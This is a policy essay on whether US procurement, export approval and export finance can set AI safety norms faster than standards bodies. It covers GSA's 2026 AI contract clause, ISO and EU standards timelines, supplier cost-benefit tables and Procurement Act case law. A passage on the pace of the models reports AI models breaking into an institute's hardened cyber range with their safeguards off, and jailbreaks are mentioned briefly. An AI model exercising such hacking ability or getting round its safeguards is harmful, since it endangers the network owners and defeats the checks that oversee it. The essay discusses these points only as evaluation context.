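# Government procurement and export finance as levers for setting AI safety practice

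## How buying, export approval and public lending can set rules for AI

Governments buy from AI companies, approve their exports and lend to their foreign buyers. In each role, a government can attach conditions, including safety conditions on how a developer tests a model, what it discloses and who may check its claims. It is unclear whether such conditions can establish safety practices faster than technical standards committees can, and whether those practices would be good.

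Suppose a benefits office wants a chatbot to help its staff answer letters from the public. If it buys one through the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the US government's common purchasing, the new contract will include a clause on large language models. As the reporter K. Sophie Will (2026) explained in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause requires the supplier, among other things, to tell the government within seven calendar days of any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 without a vote in Congress. To comply, a supplier needs a way to detect when its model's guardrails have weakened, though companies that never sell to the government can ignore the clause.

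### The steps of a federal purchase

The office first decides what it needs. If it needs a new contract above a threshold amount, it posts a solicitation on the government's website SAM.gov. The threshold was $25,000 as of the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023). The solicitation describes what the agency wants, how to bid, the deadline, and how officials will choose among the bids. In the chatbot case, it also includes the notice clause, so bidders can factor the cost of that duty into their offers.

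Agency staff then evaluate the offers against the criteria in the solicitation. For large or complex purchases, GSA may talk to bidders to clear up ambiguities or ask about their past performance. A safety requirement can be a floor, a pass/fail condition of eligibility, in which case a bidder that doesn't promise notice can't win the contract. It can also be a discriminator, a feature that improves a bid's rating without being compulsory. A bidder with outside test results would then score better, though a rival without them could still win on price.

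The agency then awards the contract to a company it has judged "responsible", the regulations' word for a supplier fit to hold one. During performance, the last stage, the supplier delivers while the agency monitors the work, pays the invoices and sometimes modifies the terms. The seven-day notice applies during this stage, which can last for years.

Many offices skip most of these steps by ordering from GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, a list of products and prices from vendors that already have open-ended contracts with GSA. One clause in those contracts can therefore reach many buyers. GSA planned to add the AI clause to them in an update scheduled for 6 November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

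### Who writes the terms

Congress requires open competition for federal contracts but lets agencies limit it in some circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* describes these exceptions. Below Congress, the president issues executive orders, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, turns policy into memoranda that agencies must follow. The main rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which includes standard contract clauses. Agencies add their own supplements, and the AI clause is in GSA's.

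The current rewrite of the FAR shows how an instruction passes down this chain. President Trump ordered the rewrite in Executive Order 14275, and OMB followed with a memorandum. On 2 May 2025 the council in charge of the FAR issued guidance that agencies should adopt its new text within 30 days of each release, as the Department of Commerce (2025) recounted when it adopted the text. Agencies do this through class deviations, which are authorised departures from the acquisition regulations for a whole class of contracts and can be used before any formal rulemaking. Wiley Rein's *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* explains that the public notice and comment required by statute come afterwards. The council did not publish its second batch of proposed rules until 18 September 2026, according to the same firm's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*.

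GSA issued its AI clause the same way. GSA (2026) told its staff that its deviations may add language that an executive order or an OMB memorandum requires. White House policy can therefore become contract text without a new statute.

The contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government, is the last person to handle the document. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement Officials Are Leading Federal AI Adoption* (2022) likened the regulations to sheet music and this officer to the conductor. The officer's discretion depends on the clause. Under an early draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the officer "must insert" the clause in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. But under the final policy, according to Will, the officer can decide whether to change existing contracts.

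The company that sells a chatbot may not have built the model inside it. Contracts deal with this through flow-down clauses, which the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors and suppliers. Without them, the duty to report weakened guardrails could fall on a reseller that doesn't know what the developer has changed.

### Export approval and public lending

An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles most commercial items. The exporter checks whether the item, destination, customer and intended use require a licence, and applies if they do. Officials from Commerce and other departments then approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. A licence for advanced AI chips might require the exporter to report where the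 customer installs them, or forbid the customer to pass them on. An exporter that rejects the conditions cannot lawfully make the sale, which gives the government more leverage than any ordinary customer has.

A designated export package instead influences companies by offering them benefits. It is a bundle of AI hardware, data systems, models, security and applications that the US government selects to promote abroad, currently through the American AI Exports Program. Companies propose a bundle, and if the Commerce Department designates it, they get official backing in foreign markets and help obtaining public finance. They must still get a licence for any chips in the bundle that need one. The government could include safety conditions in the criteria for designation.

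An export credit is public support for financing a sale abroad. If a foreign data-centre operator wants American servers but no bank will lend on terms it can meet, an export credit agency (EXIM in the United States) can lend to the operator, guarantee a bank's loan, or insure the exporter against non-payment. The loan agreement can set conditions that the borrower must meet before receiving any money, and others that apply until it has repaid the debt. The force of these conditions depends on additionality, the extent to which public support brings about a deal or safety practice that would not otherwise have happened, because a borrower that can get a private loan can take that instead.

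### Standards, regulations, contract terms and certificates

Consensus standards are the slower route to common practice. In bodies such as ISO/IEC, IEEE and CEN-CENELEC, experts from companies, governments, universities and consumer groups draft a technical standard, answer comments on it and vote, under rules that also cover the balance of interests among participants. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

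A duty to report weakened guardrails could first appear in such a standard, and developers could choose whether to adopt it. If a legislature or regulator put the same duty in a regulation, it would bind every developer within the law's scope, with a legal penalty for breach. In a contract, the duty binds only the companies that signed, for as long as the contract runs, and the government mostly has a customer's remedies, which are to withhold payment, stop using the product or end the contract.

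In certification, an outside body examines a product or a company and declares that it meets a rule, usually one that someone else wrote. Certification itself creates no duty. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes it as the formal recognition that often follows an audit. A less demanding substitute is attestation, a supplier's own signed statement that it complies.

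### The early proposals

In February 2021, Leila Doty and Lauren Sarkesian made an early case for using procurement to influence AI practice in *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. They were worried about the government's own use of AI. For example, Customs and Border Protection could not explain the failures of a biometric system because the vendor held that the technology was proprietary. They wanted agencies to demand audits, disclosure of training data and privacy statements, either in individual solicitations or in the procurement rules. They also hoped, more cautiously, that the largest vendors might improve their practices generally, because the federal government had spent over $20.7 billion on information technology and related services in fiscal year 2019, with Microsoft and Amazon among its suppliers. A few months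 later, *A National Framework for AI Procurement* (Zhang, Gordon and Jonsson, 2021) proposed a single federal framework under OMB's procurement policy office.

In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Schoemaker (2024) argues that contract rules would give the government a way to hold companies to their word, which voluntary commitments do not. He bases this on cybersecurity, where Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2002 to write security standards, and the executive branch later made them binding on suppliers through procurement rules. The resulting framework became, in a phrase he quotes, the "de facto standard" worldwide. He thinks such standards spread because companies that rebuild their processes for the government often use the same processes for commercial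 customers.

Schoemaker sees leverage in the more than $760 billion a year in federal contracts, of which AI capabilities accounted for only $3.3 billion in 2022. He would match the amount of checking to the risk of the system, and would use outside auditors but leave final approval with the government. He says NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, so before agencies could enforce it, NIST would have to add mandatory requirements and a way of assessing them, either by revising the framework or by writing a new one.

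The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, puts more emphasis on the buyer's own competence. In CDT's *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse*, Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird (2024) recommend that the FAR mention AI risks and that agencies evaluate vendors before award and monitor them afterwards. They suggest certifications similar to FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use against a common set of security controls. They expect these measures mainly to bring better treatment of the people affected by government systems. But they found that agencies have too few people with the time or expertise to oversee AI vendors, and so rely heavily on those vendors to decide how to evaluate the products and to carry out the evaluations. They add that contracts typically last five years, long enough for a model's training data to become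 outdated.

In July 2024, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, made a narrower request. It wanted high-risk AI to undergo red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, before agencies buy it (Livesay, 2024, *MITRE policy group*).

Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe procurement as one of four market mechanisms that could govern AI, alongside insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence. Any very large buyer shapes what its suppliers make, and they cite Walmart, Apple and the Pentagon as examples. They suggest that AI companies could meet set risk benchmarks in return for easier access to markets and contracts. They compare this to the US approval route for medical devices in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They think this may help align high standards across borders. They concede that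 compliance costs can keep firms out of the market, and that the scheme needs generally applicable measures of AI safety and reliability.

Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari apply the argument to American states in *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists. They value contract language because it is relatively easy to change and needs no new AI legislation. Their count suggests that states have made little use of it. In AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, 77% of provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

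Much of this writing is about fairness to people whose cases an agency decides with the help of software. A contract would need different terms to require notice when guardrails are weakened, or to require tests for dangerous capabilities in frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can do. A buyer can often judge whether a benefits tool treats claimants fairly by looking at its own cases, but it has much less evidence about what a model might do when someone else uses it.

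### Six premises

The strong version of the argument is that governments can use purchasing, export approval and public lending to establish good safety norms for AI sooner than standards bodies can. A safety norm here is an expected practice meant to reduce harm, such as testing or incident reporting. The argument also covers verification norms, which are expected ways for someone other than the developer to check a claim. The argument depends on six premises.

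1. Governments can write conditions faster than standards bodies can agree standards. The fair comparison runs to the day suppliers change what they do, since a clause that everyone ignores for two years has not been quick.
2. Suppliers will accept the conditions. A developer with plenty of other customers can refuse, raise its price, or build a separate product for the government and leave the rest of its business alone.
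3. Someone can check compliance. An official can easily see whether a notice arrived on time. It is far harder to spot the notice that a supplier should have sent and didn't.
4. The conditions will favour safety. A customer with the power to demand stronger safeguards can use it to demand weaker ones, and there is a risk of capture, in which suppliers or officials bend a rule to serve themselves at the public's expense.
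5. The conditions will spread beyond the government's own purchases, to commercial customers and other countries.
6. Governments can correct their mistakes. Haste makes errors likelier, and lock-in, where switching supplier or standard costs too much, can keep a poor choice in place long after everyone has recognised it.

Some failures weaken the case less than others. If the conditions never spread, the benefits office still has a safer chatbot, which may justify the effort. If suppliers agree to the conditions but nobody can check compliance, the government has paid for assurances it can't verify. The worst outcome is that the government chooses bad conditions, spreads and enforces them successfully, and then fails to correct them. A harmful rule would then take effect early, bind the largest developers and affect customers who had no part in writing it.

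## Speed: purchasing rules compared with consensus standards

Whether purchasing rules are faster than standards depends on which milestone is timed. A new safety practice passes four milestones on its way into general use, and they can be years apart.

- **Agreed text:** the drafters finish the wording.
- **Legal effect:** the wording binds somebody.
- **Checked compliance:** someone other than the supplier has looked at whether it does what it promised.
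- **Ordinary practice:** most developers do it, including for customers who never asked.

Claims about speed often confuse the time needed to write a rule with the time needed to change an industry. An agency can draft a contract clause in weeks, while an industry can take many years to adopt a standard, but contract clauses can also be slow to change an industry.

### How long a standard takes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A project begins with a proposal, on which members vote for 12 weeks by default. A working group of experts then drafts the standard until its members agree, and the parent committee usually comments on the result. Next, an "enquiry draft" goes to every national body, with eight weeks for translation and 12 for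 the ballot. A further vote on a final draft is optional. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides from the Norwegian national body, Standard Norge, puts the default path at up to 36 months and the shortest path, which goes straight from proposal to enquiry draft, at as few as nine.

The enquiry ballot is the main safeguard. ISO requires approval from two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. A draft that fails goes back to the committee. National bodies use the ballot period to collect comments at home, so companies and consumer groups without a seat on the committee can comment too. The official count slightly understates how long the process takes, because ISO's date planner starts counting only once members have approved the proposal.

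The best-known AI standard to come through this process is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), which sets out how an organisation should manage its development or use of AI. British readers had until 2 January 2023 to comment on the enquiry draft, according to a reminder on the AI Standards Hub, a website that tracks such work. The final draft followed on 22 September. ISO/IEC published the standard on 18 December, nearly four months after its due date and 350 days after the comment period closed.

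Companies could then seek certification against the standard. In January 2025, about 13 months after the standard was published, Anthropic announced that an outside auditor had certified the company. Such a certificate covers how a company runs its AI work, not whether a particular model passed a safety test.

IEEE, the engineers' association, took about four years to produce a standard for AI purchasing, and governments had to buy a great deal of AI in the meantime. A working group started in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and IEEE issued the standard in 2025 as IEEE 3119-2025. It describes how a public buyer should define its problem, assess vendors, write the contract and monitor what it has bought.

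### Europe's late standards

Delays in writing standards have affected the law in the European Union. The EU AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves much of the detail to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows the resulting "harmonised" standards is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Commission requested these standards in May 2023, but CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 30 April 2025. The first draft standard, on quality management, did not go out for public enquiry until October 2025.

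The Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and as late as August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Its main reason was that companies would otherwise face the duties without the standards that explain how to meet them.

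Even adopting a finished text can be slow. The joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI put the 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001 out for enquiry on 20 November 2025. The catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists 11 January 2028 as the publication date. If that date holds, the European edition will appear more than four years after the international one.

### The GSA clause, date by date

GSA's AI clause moved faster, though not as fast as the agency had hoped. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted that GSA first released it through the routine process for updating its Schedule contracts. Companies had two weeks to comment, and GSA planned to add the clause to existing contracts that spring. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) warned contractors that they would then have 60 days to accept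 it, and that contracting officers often refuse exceptions. After industry asked for more time, GSA extended the comment deadline and postponed the clause to a later update, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first public draft |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | GSA releases a draft for comment | 0 |
| 3 April | Extended comment period ends | 28 |
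| 17 June | GSA publishes a revised draft | 103 |
| 3 August | Second comment period ends | 150 |
| 28 September | GSA issues the final text as a class deviation | 206 |
| 19 October | The clause takes effect | 227 |
| 6 November | Scheduled addition to existing Schedule contracts | 245 |

The 227-day total depends on the starting point. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, say that GSA first circulated a draft in January. Wiley Rein's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA gives the same date. Counted from January, the clause took about nine months.

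A closer comparison starts when each set of drafters had a full text and comments to address. GSA took 56 days from the end of its second comment period to the final wording, while ISO/IEC took 350 days from the end of British comments to publication. Purchasing rules clearly reach an agreed text faster, and their advantage in legal effect is even larger because ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary.

The comparison gets harder after that, and neither the clause nor the standard has yet become ordinary practice. By early December the clause had been in force for less than seven weeks, too short a time to say much about compliance. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that, under the final text, a contractor shows compliance through flow-down terms, attestations from subcontractors and records of its own checks. The government also has the right to run automated tests on a model,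 but has no deadline for doing so. Checking has been slow in earlier US programmes. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme, CMMC, took years to reach contracts, and FedRAMP's reviews have delayed many cloud products.

### What the delay bought

The draft clause that GSA wanted in contracts by spring had serious faults. It covered every kind of AI system and prohibited components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. Modern AI products depend on open-source software from around the world, so many suppliers could not have complied honestly. By June, according to Letson and colleagues, GSA had narrowed the clause to large language models and replaced the ban with criteria about foreign control that allowed incidental open-source components.

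In response to the second round of comments, GSA cut most of the wording on "unbiased AI principles", which critics had called unworkable and open to political misuse. It also added a definition of protected usage data that closely resembles a test proposed at a July hearing by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University. Her reaction to the removal of the "unbiased" wording gave Will (2026) its headline, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Under GSA's original timetable, Schedule contract holders would have had 60 days to accept the March version.

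So the months between March and October were partly useful, because they served some of the purpose of an enquiry ballot on a standard. But GSA alone decided which comments to accept, and no group of objectors could have blocked the result.

### What a class deviation skips

Federal law normally requires an agency to publish a purchasing rule for comment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 60 days before the rule takes effect. This applies to rules that would impose a significant cost on contractors or reach well beyond the agency's own procedures. The agency can shorten the wait to 30 days for compelling reasons. In urgent cases it can waive the wait if it publishes the rule as temporary and takes comments for 30 days. Mansfield explains these steps, and how agencies avoid them, in *Deviations From The FAR*, a 2023 briefing paper for people who work with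 federal contracts. The waiting period lets the companies that will bear the cost point out mistakes and prepare. Formal rulemaking also requires an agency to answer the main objections in public, so a court can later judge whether it took them seriously.

A class deviation postpones formal rulemaking, because an agency can put the text into effect with an internal memorandum. When Will reported on the AI clause, GSA had set no dates for the formal rulemaking. Until that happens, the clause stays in effect unless the agency rescinds it. Such deviations can last for years, and Mansfield found a Defense Department deviation from October 2010 still on the active list in 2023.

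GSA published the June draft in the Federal Register 124 days before the clause took effect, and its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) warned that a deviation might follow. But companies had no chance to comment on the final wording before it applied. That wording includes new distinctions, such as exempting models from some foreign-control terms if their code and training data are public, but not if only their weights are. PSC, a contractors' association, recorded in August that it had asked for a phased timetable (PSC, 2026), but the final text took effect three weeks after GSA issued it.

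Few people outside an agency can stop a deviation before it takes effect. Under the rewritten FAR, the council in charge of the regulation must approve class deviations, except those that carry out executive or statutory instructions specific to one agency, according to Department of Homeland Security guidance. The business group USWCC complained that the council gets only five business days to review a deviation, and that the agency may go ahead if it hears nothing.

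Purchasing rules can take legal effect quickly, but that effect may be provisional because courts can still intervene afterwards. In disputes over fuel contracts from the 1990s, trial judges refused to enforce price clauses because the government had not published the deviations behind them. An appeals court reversed the leading decision in 2005 on other grounds, and Mansfield concluded that the legal status of unpublished deviations was uncertain. Mansfield's own training company, Don Acquisition LLC, is now testing the point with a suit filed on 21 July 2026 over how GSA put the FAR rewrite into Schedule contracts, as Schwabe's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Faces Legal Challenge* describes. The suit predates the final AI clause, and GSA's June notice probably puts that clause on firmer legal ground. Still, a ruling against the government could force GSA to unwind terms that contractors have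 already accepted and built systems around.

### The pace of the models

AI capabilities changed substantially while GSA was drafting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. By 1 December the institute had reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, AI models went from first beating the small network to reliably beating a hardened one in about eight months.

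The GSA clause took about seven months to write. An ISO project whose proposal was approved in April 2026 could take three years on the default path, until April 2029. Any requirement that named a particular test as the hard one in spring 2026 would be out of date by the time either process finished, so the clause's speed is less of an advantage than it appears.

How often a rule can change may matter more than how long it took to write. The GSA clause lets the government assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", so officials can adopt a new test without redrafting the contract. That flexibility leaves suppliers uncertain about how their models will be tested. As Letson and colleagues note, the June draft did not require the government to disclose its benchmarks or methods, and a developer cannot easily build towards a test it has never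 seen.

### Borrowed standards

Contract terms may not be faster than consensus standards, because they usually borrow their technical content from slower work. US law encourages this. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. OMB Circular A-119, which implements the law, covers purchasing as well as regulation, and agencies must report when they use a government-written standard in place of a suitable consensus one.

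GSA also drew on earlier work by NIST. Its June draft took the roles in the AI supply chain from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and the final text ties its definition of open-source components to NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST is a government agency and does not put its documents to a vote of national bodies. It still spent about two years on the framework, with several rounds of public comment, and the 227 days do not include that time.

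The wording is looser where GSA had less to borrow. The seven-day notice duty applies only to a "material change" that "materially" weakens guardrails. Honest suppliers could disagree with each other, or with their contracting officers, about whether an update qualifies. An agreed method of measurement would narrow the dispute. The government has given its rule legal effect sooner, but without such a method it may wait longer for compliance that anyone can check.

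Buyers do not always have to wait for a standard, however. Circular A-119 allows agencies to write their own requirements where no suitable consensus standard exists. A buyer could also have based its terms on the public draft of ISO/IEC 42001 about a year before publication, but drafts can change. Contractors have had this problem with the FAR rewrite, where the first proposed rules, in June 2026, differed in places from the deviation text they had already accepted.

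Asking for test results avoids some of that trouble, because a buyer can demand them as soon as a test exists. Emily Royall, who led technology evaluation for the City of San Antonio, argues in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) that public buyers should write performance benchmarks into shared contracts. Her team ran nearly 30 pilot projects and found that many AI products performed poorly outside the settings their makers had trained them for. She points to existing research tests of accuracy and of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

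Royall acknowledges that benchmarks suited to many public-sector uses had not been written, and that AI lacked the independent laboratories that test other goods before governments buy them. San Antonio put requirements based on its own trials into its purchasing, but found that it was too small a customer to make them work.

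## What a government buyer can make suppliers accept

The US federal government is a far larger customer than San Antonio, but the leading AI developers now have so much other business that they can afford to turn down its contracts. The terms a government can impose on them depend on how much they would lose by refusing and on what the law lets it ask for.

### When a supplier says yes

A supplier does better by accepting a condition when

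*G* + *K* > *C* + *F*

where, over a year:

- *G* is the government revenue at stake, meaning the sales it would lose by refusing
- *K* is the commercial value of the credential, meaning extra business from other customers who find it reassuring
- *C* is the cost of compliance, such as staff, tests and records
- *F* is the value of the freedom given up, such as the freedom to release a model without waiting.

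Revenue overstates *G* somewhat, because a company that loses a customer also saves the cost of serving it.

The figures below are hypothetical, although the large developer's sales of $50 billion a year match OpenAI's. The small developer sells $20 million a year, including $8 million to the government. The two conditions are the duty to report weakened guardrails and a duty to run safety tests on every model and wait for the results before release. The testing duty costs either company 2% of a year's sales.

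| $ million a year | Large: notice | Large: test all models | Small: notice | Small: test all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government revenue (*G*) | 500 | 500 | 8 | 8 |
| Credential (*K*) | 0 | 200 | 0 | 2 |
| **Gain from accepting** | 500 | 700 | 8 | 10 |
| Compliance (*C*) | 20 | 100 | 1 | 12 |
| Freedom (*F*) | 30 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Cost of accepting** | 50 | 1,100 | 1.1 | 12.4 |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

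Both companies accept the notice duty but refuse the tests, for different reasons. The large developer objects to the wait, which costs it twice its government revenue. It would still refuse if the government paid for the tests, but would accept if the wait were a third as long. The small developer could accept the wait but can't afford the tests. It would agree if the government ran them and cut the developer's costs to $3 million.

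Delay has also been an issue in real negotiations. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, reports that the White House cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30 in its June 2026 order on voluntary testing, after technology leaders objected to the draft.

A supplier can also formally accept the terms but limit their effect by building a separate product for the government, which reduces *F* to almost zero. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warned of such federal-only versions in *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, its comment on the March draft of the GSA clause. It also warned of fewer suppliers, slower updates and higher prices. A separate version may protect the benefits office, but it doesn't benefit the supplier's other customers.

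### Federal spending and developers' revenue

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) identifies 1,743 federal contracts that mentioned AI in their descriptions and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to these contracts, which could be worth up to $91.8 billion. The committed money averages a little under $3 billion a year, but the current rate is probably higher because spending has risen quickly.

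OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). Average federal AI spending would make up about 6% of that if all of it went to OpenAI. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At these rates, the two companies together bring in about $118 billion a year, roughly 40 times average federal AI spending.

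The contract search misses AI that agencies buy under other descriptions. Schoemaker's figure for 2022 alone, $3.3 billion, is several times the total Denford and colleagues found for a longer period that included 2022. But even if their search missed four-fifths of the spending, the true total would be only about 12% of the two companies' revenue, and much of that spending goes to other firms.

The companies' own federal business is smaller still. Anthropic expected more than $500 million in recurring public-sector revenue in 2026, according to court filings summarised in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales, harm reputation*. That is less than 1% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI's pilot project with the Defense Department is capped at $200 million, which the research firm TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir* put at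 0.8% of the company's revenue rate in early 2026. It would be 0.4% of the November rate. OpenAI also offered each agency a year of ChatGPT for $1, so immediate revenue can't have been its main reason for selling to them.

These ratios suggest that direct purchasing can win small concessions from the largest developers, such as notices, records and tests of the product on sale, but is unlikely to win long delays or restrictions on their commercial products. The leverage is also concentrated in the Department of Defense, which accounts for 98.9% of the potential contract value that Denford and colleagues counted. All other agencies combined account for about $1.1 billion, so a safety condition that the Pentagon declines to use would cover little of the total.

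Smaller suppliers are in a weaker position. Of the firms with federal AI contracts, 87% have only one or two, and some may depend on that work. An expensive condition could drive these firms out while barely affecting the developers whose models cause the most concern.

The government also has indirect leverage, because its contractors buy AI too. Agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026), a dashboard from Congress's auditors. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company's finance chief estimated it could lose half or more of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. He put the possible loss in 2026 across the whole business at several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about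 being associated with it.

Anthropic was suing at the time and had reason to stress the harm, and a blacklisting is much harsher than losing a bid. Even so, the episode shows that *G* can be many times larger than a developer's direct federal sales. But a large *G* does not guarantee acceptance, since Anthropic kept refusing the Pentagon's terms.

### From voluntary framework to condition of sale

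Tillipman thinks suppliers usually fight over the terms of government business but rarely turn it down. The government is their customer, and it also writes the purchasing rules and decides who may bid. She describes three ways it can use this position to make a voluntary framework compulsory for suppliers.

A statute is the most formal way to set terms for suppliers. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, so vendors had to document that their products complied. A statute has the firmest authority and receives the most public debate, but it needs a majority in Congress.

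The executive branch can also turn its own policy into contract terms, as it did with the GSA clause and an order against "woke AI". To carry out that order, the Department of Energy told its contracting officers to insert a clause on "unbiased AI principles", made compliance material to award and payment, and warned that it could terminate contracts for breaches. A clause could require a safety test in the same way, but a president can also use such clauses for whatever else the administration wants from AI.

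The least visible pathway is the individual solicitation. An agency can give bidders credit for taking part in a voluntary testing scheme, or a contracting officer can consider participation when judging whether a bidder is "responsible". Neither step needs a new law or a government-wide clause. An outsider would have to read many solicitations to notice that the voluntary scheme had become hard to avoid.

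### Floors and discriminators

Along any of these pathways, an agency can make the safety practice a floor, which every bidder must meet, or a discriminator, which improves a bidder's chance of winning. Suppose outside test results would raise one bidder's chance of winning a $100 million contract from 30% to 45%. As a discriminator, the results are worth an expected $15 million in revenue to that bidder. If the agency makes them a floor, the bidder has no chance without them and, assuming the same 45% chance with them, they are worth an expected $45 million.

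A floor therefore puts more pressure on suppliers, but the agency risks losing a good bidder that refuses. A discriminator avoids that risk, although a company with a much better or cheaper product can ignore it. Tillipman argues that discriminators are often more powerful at first because they change suppliers' behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. Once most bidders have the test results, the agency can turn the discriminator into a floor without excluding many of them.

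Tillipman points out that agencies' purchasing staff generally can't assess an advanced model's hacking abilities themselves, so they will tend to rely on a central evaluation. Taking part in that evaluation could then serve as a credential that helps a developer win business, even when the solicitation doesn't mention it.

### Reaching developers that never sign

Many agencies will buy a frontier model inside another company's product. The Energy Department's clause covers these purchases because it also applies to subcontractors at every tier.

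Contractors also have reason to pass terms on to their suppliers when the clause doesn't require it. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover triple damages from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. A contractor that certifies compliance may be liable if its model supplier has broken the rules. Tillipman expects contractors to protect themselves by adding terms to subcontracts, reseller agreements and the agreements for using a model over the internet. These terms would, for example, require incident reporting and cooperation with audits and limit training with government data, and they could bind a developer that has never signed a government contract.

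But a contractor that passes a duty on to its own supplier may lack the leverage to enforce it. Suppose the company that sells the benefits office its chatbot pays a large developer $2 million a year for access to a model. The company needs prompt notice if the model's guardrails are weakened, so it asks the developer for special terms. The developer's *G* is then only $2 million, and it may well refuse. The contractor must then find another model, give up the federal sale or carry the risk itself.

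The developer has more reason to agree if hundreds of contractors request identical wording, which favours a common clause over terms that each agency writes for itself. The clause must also require something the developer is willing to share. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling disclosure of sensitive data such as model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

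### The Procurement Act and the vaccine mandate

The government might go further and require all developers that supply it to run safety tests on all their models, including those it does not buy. This could improve safety, because a developer's most dangerous model may be one it sells only to others or keeps for itself, but the legal argument for the requirement is much weaker than the safety argument.

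The Procurement Act of 1949 is meant to provide an "economical and efficient system" of federal purchasing, and it lets the president set policies to carry out its provisions. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld an order that made contractors follow wage and price standards, because it found a "sufficiently close nexus" (connection) between the order and the goals of economy and efficiency. By 2003 the same court was applying this test so leniently that it could uphold an order even if the order might raise the government's costs.

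President Biden relied on the Act in September 2021 when he ordered agencies to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees. The government argued that fewer absences would make contractors more efficient. The federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits blocked the mandate, while the Ninth Circuit upheld it, according to *A Missed Opportunity* in the Cardozo Law Review.

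The Eleventh Circuit's reasoning in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022) is the hardest to reconcile with a broad safety condition. The judges held that the Procurement Act's purpose of economy and efficiency does not itself give the president any power. A president can only direct agencies in using powers that Congress has given them, and agencies may restrict bidders only as far as their own needs require or another law authorises. The judges distinguished sharply between specifying the features of a purchase and setting health standards for a supplier's whole workforce, and they wanted clear authorisation from Congress for such a consequential power. They conceded that the vaccine mandate for federal contractors might well have survived if a perceived link to efficiency were enough.

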